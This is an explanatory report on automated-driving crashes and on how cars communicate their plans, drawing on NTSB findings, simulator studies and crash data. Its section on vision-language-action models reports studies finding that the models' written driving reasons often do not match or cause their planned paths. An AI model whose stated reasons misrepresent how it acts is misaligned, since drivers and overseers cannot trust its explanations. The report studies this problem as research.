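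| Time before impact | What the software took the pedestrian for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) | Carried on |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere | Carried on |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Carried on |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane | Carried on |
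| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere | Carried on |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Carried on |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Found the steering plan no longer possible; held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

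The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and tracked the pedestrian until the crash. The problem was how the software used the detections. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. It had to track someone consistently as a pedestrian before it could predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

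The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². Uber had designed the car to wait one second before braking in such cases, so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave no alert when this delay began. When it ended, the system still could not avoid the crash within its braking limit, and its design did not let it brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

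According to the NTSB, the same car did sound an alert for other problems, such as when a sensor failed or when it was about to leave its mapped area. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted the operator that the system was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but in the crash the first one came 0.2 seconds and less than 4 metres before impact.

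#### Would seeing the plan have helped?

The operator, who was watching television on her phone, looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driver could have done this by watching the road, without seeing the car's plan. The Tempe crash is therefore mainly a case of inattention that Uber did little to prevent. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator.

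Even a watchful operator could have misjudged what the car was doing. The tablet on the centre console displayed the route and the car's movement while it was driving. The software's changing classifications would have been a useful warning, but they were only in the computer's log. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the car began to slow slightly because it had planned a right turn at the next junction. An operator watching the pedestrian could easily have thought the car was slowing for her and waited.

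An alert at the start of the one-second pause, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late for the operator to prevent the crash by braking. At the car's speed, and with the hardest braking that police measured at the site, the operator would have had to start braking within about 0.1 seconds. An alert when the software was switching between labels, nearly 4 seconds before impact, would have given the operator more time. But software in development may switch labels often, and an alert at every switch could produce so many false alarms that operators would learn to ignore them.

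Uber could have relied on a simpler safeguard, the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

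After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system active, let its own software brake to soften an impact, and phased out the pause. It also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

### Does seeing more lead to better takeovers?

Several simulator experiments suggest that drivers take over better when the car shows how uncertain it is. In a 2013 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, seven bars in the instrument cluster showed how certain the system was. Drivers with the bars took over faster than drivers without them, and could also spend longer on other tasks. That is a good result for Level 3, where drivers may look away, but the longer time on other tasks would be a concern in a Level 2 car.

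Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a single symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. The participants did other tasks but had to cooperate with the automation to drive safely. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also better understood the situation and the system's fallibility, yet they trusted the system more.

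*Automation Transparency* reports a simulator study in which drivers with a display of the car's uncertainty adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, and took over more safely. But the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. A follow-up experiment gave drivers a separate uncertainty level for each of the car's functions. Less experienced drivers benefited most, and interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major reason the display didn't help more.

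Uncertainty displays can only show uncertainty that the software has detected. An experimenter can make the symbol appear before a failure, but on the road, a car that fails to detect a lane closure may still show seven full bars. An uncertainty display would probably help most in fog or where lane markings are faded, because the software can often detect that its information is poor. It would probably help least when the software fails without detecting a problem.

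#### What the car did, or why

Other researchers have tested explanations in words. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked automatically in emergencies. A voice told some students what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both in one message. The rest heard nothing.

Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 for those who heard both parts of the message. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive. The combined message led to the safest driving but also made people anxious, perhaps because they had too much to take in at once.

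The evidence for this is fairly weak. Of six driving measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, only road-edge excursions showed a significant effect. If six independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Giving the reason without the announcement also made no difference to lane-keeping, although drivers accepted the system more readily when they heard a reason. The students were steering throughout, so the experiment did not test a takeover.

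University of Michigan researchers found that explanations raised trust when the car gave them before it acted but made little difference afterwards, according to DBusiness' *report trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*. More fundamentally, an explanation given afterwards comes too late to help a driver who has to take over.

Many studies in this field treat greater trust as a success. Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues argue in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* for showing drivers the car's interpretation of the scene and its planned actions because this can increase their trust. More trust may be enough for a passenger who never has to drive, but it helps a Level 2 driver only if the car's abilities justify it. All of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments had reported high trust, so a display that makes a car seem more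 competent than it is could delay takeovers. A better measure of a display is whether drivers step in when the car's plan is wrong and leave the car alone when the plan is right.

### Cars that give reasons in words

Engineers are now building vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output a path for the car along with a written reason for it. If the text reflected how the model chose the path, it could give drivers the explanation that an ordinary end-to-end network does not provide.

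Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A language model then writes a short reason that links something in the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing down for speed bumps. A separate decoder uses this text and the images to generate a path for about the next 6 seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, according to *Alpamayo-R1*.

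Nvidia trained the model partly by rewarding it when its reasons matched its actions, and reports that this made the two 37% more consistent. It also reports up to 12% better planning in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. Neither figure shows that the reason caused the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models produce text and a path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. The text and path can agree most of the time and still disagree in an unusual scene, where a driver would need the explanation most.

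#### Changing the reason to see if the path changes

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the car's decision. Researchers can test whether the explanation affects the car's path by changing only the text. If the explanation is faithful, replacing "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear" should change the path.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by changing the meaning of their reasoning text and measuring how far the planned path moved. It compared each change with a rewording that kept the meaning, to exclude effects of the wording alone, and used the effect of blanking out the cameras as a yardstick. In Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's newer model, changing the meaning moved the path by about 0.5 to 0.6 metres on average, or 14% to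 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The paths of two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, changed more when the text was removed or replaced with meaningless filler than they did with most changes in its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched their stated directions when no one interfered with the models. When Alpamayo 1.5 output a plan to move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one set. The test may undercount matches when the movement is small, because a car that edges left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, a driver could not have used Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction to predict where the car would go.

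Researchers disagree about how much Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning affects its driving. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber AV Labs, inserted false reasons to brake while the model drove along an empty simulated road. When the text mentioned a non-existent vehicle, the car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been after 5.9 seconds. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons for the same scene, including emergency braking and strong acceleration, but the model produced nearly the same path each time.

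Part of the gap comes from the measurements. In the Uber study, each false reason shortened the predicted path by only about 0.4 metres over 2 seconds. The 20-metre difference arose because the model kept receiving the false reason and each new plan started from a lower speed. The simulated images were also unlike Nvidia's training data, which probably made the model rely less on its cameras and more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe their effect sizes as likely upper limits. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the text can influence Alpamayo 1.5, but that the cameras and the car's recent motion usually matter more.

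The Uber study also shows that a model's explanations can mislead even when they match its actions. ORION's stated intentions matched its speed better than either Alpamayo model's did. Yet when the researchers shuffled the words of one of its explanations into nonsense, the effect on the path stayed almost the same. Filling the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. A driver who compared ORION's explanations with its behaviour would have found them convincing, even though this test suggests that their meaning had little influence on the path.

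Earlier work raised similar doubts. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that models planned about as well without the reasoning, but much worse without information about the car's motion and route. *Seeing Is Not Steering* reports that other researchers found small changes to the images could alter Alpamayo-R1's actions, even causing a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

Researchers are looking for remedies. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for faithful reasoning as well as for an accurate path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies software that checks, while the car is moving, whether the text and the path agree. Such a check could catch a car that steers right when its text describes a move to the left, but it could not catch a car that has missed a lane closure, because the text and the path would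 still agree.

Even a written explanation that accurately gives the car's reasons may come too late to help the driver take over. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a ten-word explanation takes 2.5 seconds to read. A car at 100 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time, which is more than it needs to stop.

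## What have crash investigations found?

Crash investigators can often check a driver's account against the car's records. The best-documented crashes with assisted driving involve Level 2 systems, so the driver was responsible for noticing the hazard. In most of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had several seconds to react, but the car gave little or no warning.

Two of these crashes involved Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. In early 2024, eight days apart, two Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people in total. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both. In each case, the recorders showed that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

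### A stopped car in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died.

The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just avoided the Honda with a quick lane change, and estimated that she saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her, so the Honda did not suddenly appear from behind another car as the object did in the Volvo experiments.

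BlueCruise alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. It issued each alert because he had been looking away from the road for at least 5 seconds, not to warn him about the Honda. The driver did not recall any alerts, and the module that would have recorded a collision warning failed to save its data.

The driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station and that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the centre screen. The record from the camera facing him shows much more than a glance:

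| Time before impact | Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for 1 of the last 5 seconds. His longest single glance lasted 0.4 seconds, a figure the NTSB elsewhere incorrectly gives as the total. When investigators included the two earlier alerts, they estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

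Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. A still image taken 2 seconds before impact appears to show the driver's left eye closed and his right eye partly open, which could suggest drowsiness. But people also lower their eyelids when they look down at a screen, and the gaze record shows him looking at the screen at that moment.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which resulted from relying too heavily on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Investigators could not establish why the Honda's driver had stopped there, but his blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be the reason.

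### Could braking still have helped?

The gaze record makes it possible to estimate what the driver could still have done after each look at the road. The NTSB cites a simulator study of manual driving in which people took about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short look away, and about 2 seconds after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. In its own braking example, the NTSB assumes a deceleration of 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and 0.2 seconds for braking to build up.

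If we count those 0.2 seconds as a delay with no braking, a car at 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second) needs

0.2 × 33.4 + 33.4²/(2 × 9.8) ≈ 64 metres

to stop. It covers that distance in 1.9 seconds at its original speed, so the driver had to brake at least 1.9 seconds before reaching the Honda.

| Driver recognises the danger | Response time | Braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 s before impact | 1.5 s | 2.1 s before | Stops about 7 metres short |
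| 3.6 s before impact | 2.0 s | 1.6 s before | Hits the Honda at about 31 mph (51 km/h) |
| 1.6 s before impact | 1.5 s | 0.1 s before | Hits the Honda at about 75 mph |
| 1.6 s before impact | 2.0 s | Too late | Hits the Honda at about 75 mph |

The glance at 1.6 seconds came too late for any realistic response, so the glance at 3.6 seconds was the last one that could have made a difference. Even a slow response then might have saved the Honda's driver. In a study cited by the NTSB, the estimated probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

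These results assume very hard braking. A driver who responded to the first glance in 1.5 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would still have hit the Honda at about 22 mph.

The first glance alone was also probably not enough for anyone to recognise the danger. In those 0.4 seconds, the Ford's distance from the Honda fell from about 120 to 107 metres. Because an object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, the Honda's image grew by only about an eighth. During the second glance it grew by a third, a much clearer sign that the Honda was not moving. The driver also had no reason to expect a stopped car on a quiet motorway. In a laboratory study in which only 1% of driving scenes contained a hazard, people given a brief view of each scene missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

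The alert 8 seconds before impact gave the driver a better chance to avoid the crash. The Honda was then about 267 metres away. If he had looked up, kept watching and started to brake 2 seconds after the alert, he could have stopped in time with a moderate deceleration of about 2.8 m/s².

### Alcohol, speed and a phone in Philadelphia

On 3 March 2024, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, again with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed two men, one standing beside the cars and the other getting out of his.

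The road was in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The driver told police that she had been going no faster than about 64 mph, but the car's data showed about 71 to 72 mph throughout the last 5 seconds.

She also acknowledged drinking. A hospital blood test about 3.5 hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, then added 0.01 to 0.025 for each hour since the crash to account for the alcohol her body had eliminated. It estimated her level at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19, roughly twice the legal standard of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, but investigators could not determine how much it impaired her because they did not know when the blood sample tested for cannabis was taken.

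Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car alerted the driver to look at the road. For the last 5 seconds, its camera system classified her as looking ahead. But an image taken 2 seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. In a later test, investigators found that the camera system could not distinguish a driver looking at a phone in that position from one looking at the road.

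With no car in between, the Ford's driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 160 metres away, but a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her shortened the time she had to see it. The Genesis swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's recorder saved only 2 seconds of data from before the impact, too little to show when the Genesis had moved out of the way.

Her speed also increased the distance she needed to stop. With a 2-second response and the braking assumptions used for San Antonio, a driver at 72.4 mph has to recognise a stationary car from about 125 metres away to stop in time, compared with 65 metres at 45 mph. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was impairment, together with distraction that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It listed her speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's decision to let the system run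 so far above the speed limit.

The evidence for overreliance is weaker here than in San Antonio. Investigators never interviewed the driver and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance from the earlier alert and from how she apparently held her phone to avoid another one. Their inference is plausible, but a driver with that much alcohol in her blood might also have crashed without any automation. About 30% of US traffic deaths occur in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver.

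### Why the cars did not brake

Both cars had automatic emergency braking, which is separate from BlueCruise and should brake when a collision is imminent. It was switched on in both cars but did not trigger in either crash. Adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, could also have slowed the cars, but Ford designed it so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving.

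Ford made this choice because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous in fast traffic. Both cars were travelling above 65 mph, so their cruise control was not designed to respond to stopped vehicles. Drivers could hardly have known this, since the NTSB notes that the owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but doesn't mention the 65 mph cut-off. An owner who has often felt the car brake for stopped traffic at 50 mph could reasonably expect it to do the same at 70.

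Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it requires the radar and the camera together to identify a hazard with high confidence. The Philadelphia car's log shows how far it was from that:

| Time before impact | What the radar and camera registered together |
|---|---|
| 2.0–1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, one lane to the right (probably the Genesis) |
| 1.6–0.6 s | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead |
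| 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle 8 metres ahead |
| 0.2–0 s | A request for a collision warning |

The system rated its confidence in the stationary vehicle at 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. Investigators could see the Elantra about 30 metres away in a picture the camera took 1 second before impact, but the software had not identified it as a threat. The investigators could not tell whether the collision warning reached the driver, but it would have come too late anyway.

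A lower confidence threshold alone would have made little difference. If the car had requested full braking as soon as it registered the Elantra, 15 metres away, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 66 mph. To stop in time, it would have had to detect the Elantra at least 60 metres away.

These speeds were also well above those at which safety organisations tested emergency braking when the cars were new:

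| Test or rule | Speed when approaching a stopped car |
|---|---|
| US government rating programme | Up to 25 mph |
| IIHS | Up to 25 mph |
| Euro NCAP, the European rating programme | Up to 50 mph (80 km/h) |
| US standard, mandatory for most new cars from September 2029 | Must avoid a collision up to 62 mph and must brake up to 90 mph |

The Mach-E did well in all three organisations' tests. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to respond to a stationary vehicle when travelling at high speed in the dark. Its good ratings were therefore little evidence of how the car would behave in these two crashes.

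The new standard would cover similar situations, but it does not specify how much a car must slow down when travelling faster than 62 mph. In an example for the San Antonio crash, the NTSB estimated that braking automatically from 146 feet (45 metres) away could cut the impact speed from 74 to about 39 mph, but it called the benefit above 62 mph speculative. In Philadelphia, the standard would have required a car obeying the 45 mph limit to stop before reaching the Elantra.

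### Mountain View: when the car steers the wrong way

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot was approaching a left exit in Mountain View, California, when it steered out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the exit ramp and the main road. The triangle ended at a concrete barrier with a crash cushion in front of it. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion, and nobody had replaced it.

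The car began to steer left about 6 seconds before impact and gave no alert. After leaving the lane, it was no longer following the vehicle ahead, so it sped up from about 62 to 71 mph towards the cruising speed the driver had set. The planning software may have treated the path as an empty lane. Emergency braking did not activate, and the driver, who neither braked nor steered, died in the crash.

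In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the steering error to the limits of Autopilot's vision software. It said the driver did not respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. In its Ford report, the NTSB called his behaviour a clear example of intentional misuse, because he was playing a game on his phone while the automation was on.

Six seconds is long enough for a watchful driver to correct a drift, and attentive drivers in the BMW experiment near Phoenix needed far less. But the drifts in that experiment were sudden, whereas a smooth move between two painted lines can feel like normal lane-keeping. The driver's family said he had previously complained that Autopilot steered towards the same barrier. If so, he knew about the error but was not watching for it.

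### The Xiaomi SU7 and a fast takeover

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three people. The driver was using navigation assist, a Level 2 system, at 116 km/h. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. Xiaomi published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
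| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering left and pressing the brake pedal part of the way |
| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits a concrete barrier, after a last recorded speed of about 97 km/h |

The obstacle warning came about 2 to 4 seconds before impact. The driver took over about a second later, much faster than the 2.72-second average in takeover experiments, but still crashed. A driver who takes over in that average time and brakes hard at 8 m/s² needs about 4.7 seconds of warning to stop from 116 km/h.

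The timeline comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how the public saw the crash. Its timestamps are in whole seconds, so the takeover time is uncertain by up to a second either way. If the sequence is right, slow reactions do not explain the crash, although a driver who had been watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the car detected them. Xiaomi also said the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, a limit that matters most at a lane closure.

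### Key Largo and the Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, near Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on reached the end of a road at a T-junction. It passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. He testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. The car's data can confirm the pedal's position but not what he expected.

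In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

Lawyers for the victims argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads. Tesla argued that no car of that time could have prevented the crash, because the driver was pressing the accelerator. The jury's percentages assign legal responsibility. They don't mean that Autopilot raised the risk of the crash by a third, or that better software would have prevented it.

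### What NHTSA has found about Tesla's systems

NHTSA examines patterns across many crashes to decide whether a vehicle has a defect. It opened an inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of collisions with emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024.

In 2022, the agency published results for 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than 1 second before impact. Most drivers therefore had time to see the danger, but those who waited for Autopilot to disengage had almost no time left to act.

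By the end of the inquiry, NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of the crashes the agency examined, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot led drivers to expect more than it could do, which resulted in foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall's changes were sufficient.

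The NTSB explains that carmakers must report a serious crash if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Such a crash therefore still enters federal records if Autopilot switches off just before impact. The NHTSA figures do not establish a motive for these late shutoffs, though some people suspected that they were meant to let Tesla claim Autopilot was not in use.

NHTSA has also been investigating Full Self-Driving:

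- *EA26002* concerns late or missing warnings in poor visibility, including the nine crashes described earlier. It is an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation, after which the agency can seek a recall.
- *PE25012* concerns traffic violations, such as driving through red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, after 58 reports of violations.

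In the second investigation, the agency set out to examine whether drivers had any warning of what the car was about to do and enough time to stop it. A car that slows for a red light and then sets off again gives the driver little warning before it moves. But many of the reports come from drivers, and an open investigation does not establish that the car has a defect.

### Was the system really driving?

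Reports that a system was on during a crash can mislead. For example, in July, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver in a fatal 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, had overridden the software. NHTSA was also investigating.

"Engaged", "in use" and "in control" can mean different things. A driver who presses the accelerator may override the car's speed control while the automatic steering stays on, as in Key Largo. If a driver switches the system off 20 seconds before a crash, the carmaker still has to report the crash under the 30-second rule. An override does not establish the cause of a crash. Drivers may press the accelerator because they mistake it for the brake, because the car is hesitating, or because they do not know which functions are on.

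*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes crashes in which federal records list one of the systems as engaged. The records are redacted, so the public has little information for judging what the system did or whether the driver intervened.

Early accounts can also be wrong about the hazard. In San Antonio, NTSB investigators initially reported a witness's statement that the Honda's tail and hazard lights were off. Police video taken after the crash showed a hazard light flashing. A laboratory examination then found a stretched bulb filament, which happens when a hot, lit bulb is jolted by a sudden impact. The NTSB concluded that at least some of the lights had probably been on.

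### What a crash record can show about cause

Recorders show what a driver did much better than why he did it. The San Antonio data show that the driver looked at a screen and did not brake. Overreliance is an inference from that behaviour, his familiarity with the car and the alerts he had received. He might have looked at the same directions for as long while steering by hand, although he would then have had to look up to stay in his lane.

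The data also have gaps. Uber's test car in Tempe logged more than 5 seconds of its software's decisions, but the Ford in Philadelphia saved only 2 seconds of sensor data, with small, blurred images. In San Antonio, the equivalent module saved nothing, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda. Investigators needed Ford's help to read much of the data, and the NTSB notes that without that help they could not have established that BlueCruise was on.

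Other drivers who met the same hazard offer a rough comparison. In San Antonio, the driver of the car ahead avoided the Honda, which supports the finding that an attentive driver could have done so. In Philadelphia, police reported no sign that the driver of the Genesis was distracted or impaired, yet she avoided the stopped cars but lost control, so even a driver who reacted could have crashed there.

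Investigators also study only crashes. Suppose 1,000 drivers using Level 2 systems come upon a stopped car that the system has missed. The 950 who are watching all avoid it, and 10 of the 50 who are not watching crash. Investigators would find an inattentive driver in every crash, even though 95% of the drivers were paying attention. The crashes would show that inattention is dangerous when the system fails, but not how common it is. NTSB (2026) attributes both Ford crashes partly to overreliance, but that finding concerns only two drivers. To find out whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents, researchers also need to know how often drivers using it avoid a crash, and how often people driving by hand hit stopped cars.

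## Can monitoring the driver keep the driver ready?

The Fords that hit stopped vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia both had a camera pointed at the driver's face. In the last 5 seconds before impact, one car's software rated the driver as attentive, and the other's recorded the driver as looking ahead. Monitoring can shorten a long lapse of attention, but it relies on the position of the hands, head and eyes, which only roughly indicates whether someone could take over.

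### What the sensors measure

The simplest driver monitoring systems use a sensor in the steering wheel. A torque sensor detects turning force, so the driver has to move the wheel slightly, and the sensor can miss a hand that is only resting there. A capacitive sensor detects touch, even if the driver doesn't turn the wheel. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking. The NTSB has urged six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a more effective method.

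A camera provides more direct evidence. Software finds the driver's face, estimates gaze direction and matches it to a zone such as the windscreen, the instruments or the centre screen. In the Ford, only a gaze at the windscreen counts as looking at the road. The estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, according to the NTSB, or about 6.6 cm at the lower edge of the windscreen.

Some ways of looking away are harder for a camera to detect than others. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will miss a glance down at a phone if the driver's head stays facing forward.

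Some cameras also check for closed eyes and slow blinks, which can indicate drowsiness. The camera in the two Fords checked only for distraction. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from irregular steering, but it works only while a person is steering, so it is unavailable when BlueCruise is on.

### From the first alert to a lockout

The Ford issues an alert when the driver has looked away from the windscreen for 5 seconds, and the warnings escalate if the driver does not look back. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar sequence for Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on a torque sensor.

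| | Ford BlueCruise (2022 car) | Tesla Autopilot (2020 car) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Driver looks away for 5 seconds | Too little force on the wheel |
| First alert | Message, usually with a chime | Message and flashing light, no sound |
| If the driver does not respond | Continuous sound, then a warning the driver can feel | Short tones, then a continuous tone |
| Last resort | Brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop | Slows the car and locks the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip |

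Carmakers often start with a mild alert because a sudden loud one could annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. Slowing the car makes the warning hard to ignore and would reduce the force of a crash if the driver had passed out. But it also leaves a slow car in a traffic lane, so some cars call for help at the same time. A lockout is meant to discourage the next lapse, and does nothing for the driver's attention at that moment.

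In the Tesla study, alert sequences that went beyond the first stage lasted 18 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 560 metres. The longest lasted 38 seconds, in which a car at that speed would travel about 1.2 km.

### A glance that resets the clock

The Ford's timer reset whenever the camera detected a look at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. In San Antonio, each of the driver's looks at the centre screen was shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices. The software therefore rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, although he spent 4 of the last 5 seconds looking at the screen.

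A timer that adds up the time spent looking away can catch this pattern. Euro NCAP defines repeated short distraction as a total of 10 seconds away from the road within any 30 seconds. Suppose a driver keeps looking at a screen for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second:

| Time | Driver looks at | Single-glance timer at the end | Total time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
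| 2.5–3 s | Road | 0 s | 2.5 s |
| 3–5.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| 5.5–6 s | Road | 0 s | 5 s |
| 6–8.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 8.5–9 s | Road | 0 s | 7.5 s |
| 9–11.5 s | Screen | 2.5 s | 10 s (alert) |

A single-glance timer set to 5 seconds would never go off, however long the driver kept this up. The cumulative timer alerts the driver after 11.5 seconds. By then, a car at 100 km/h has travelled about 320 metres, and the driver has looked at the road for a total of 1.5 seconds.

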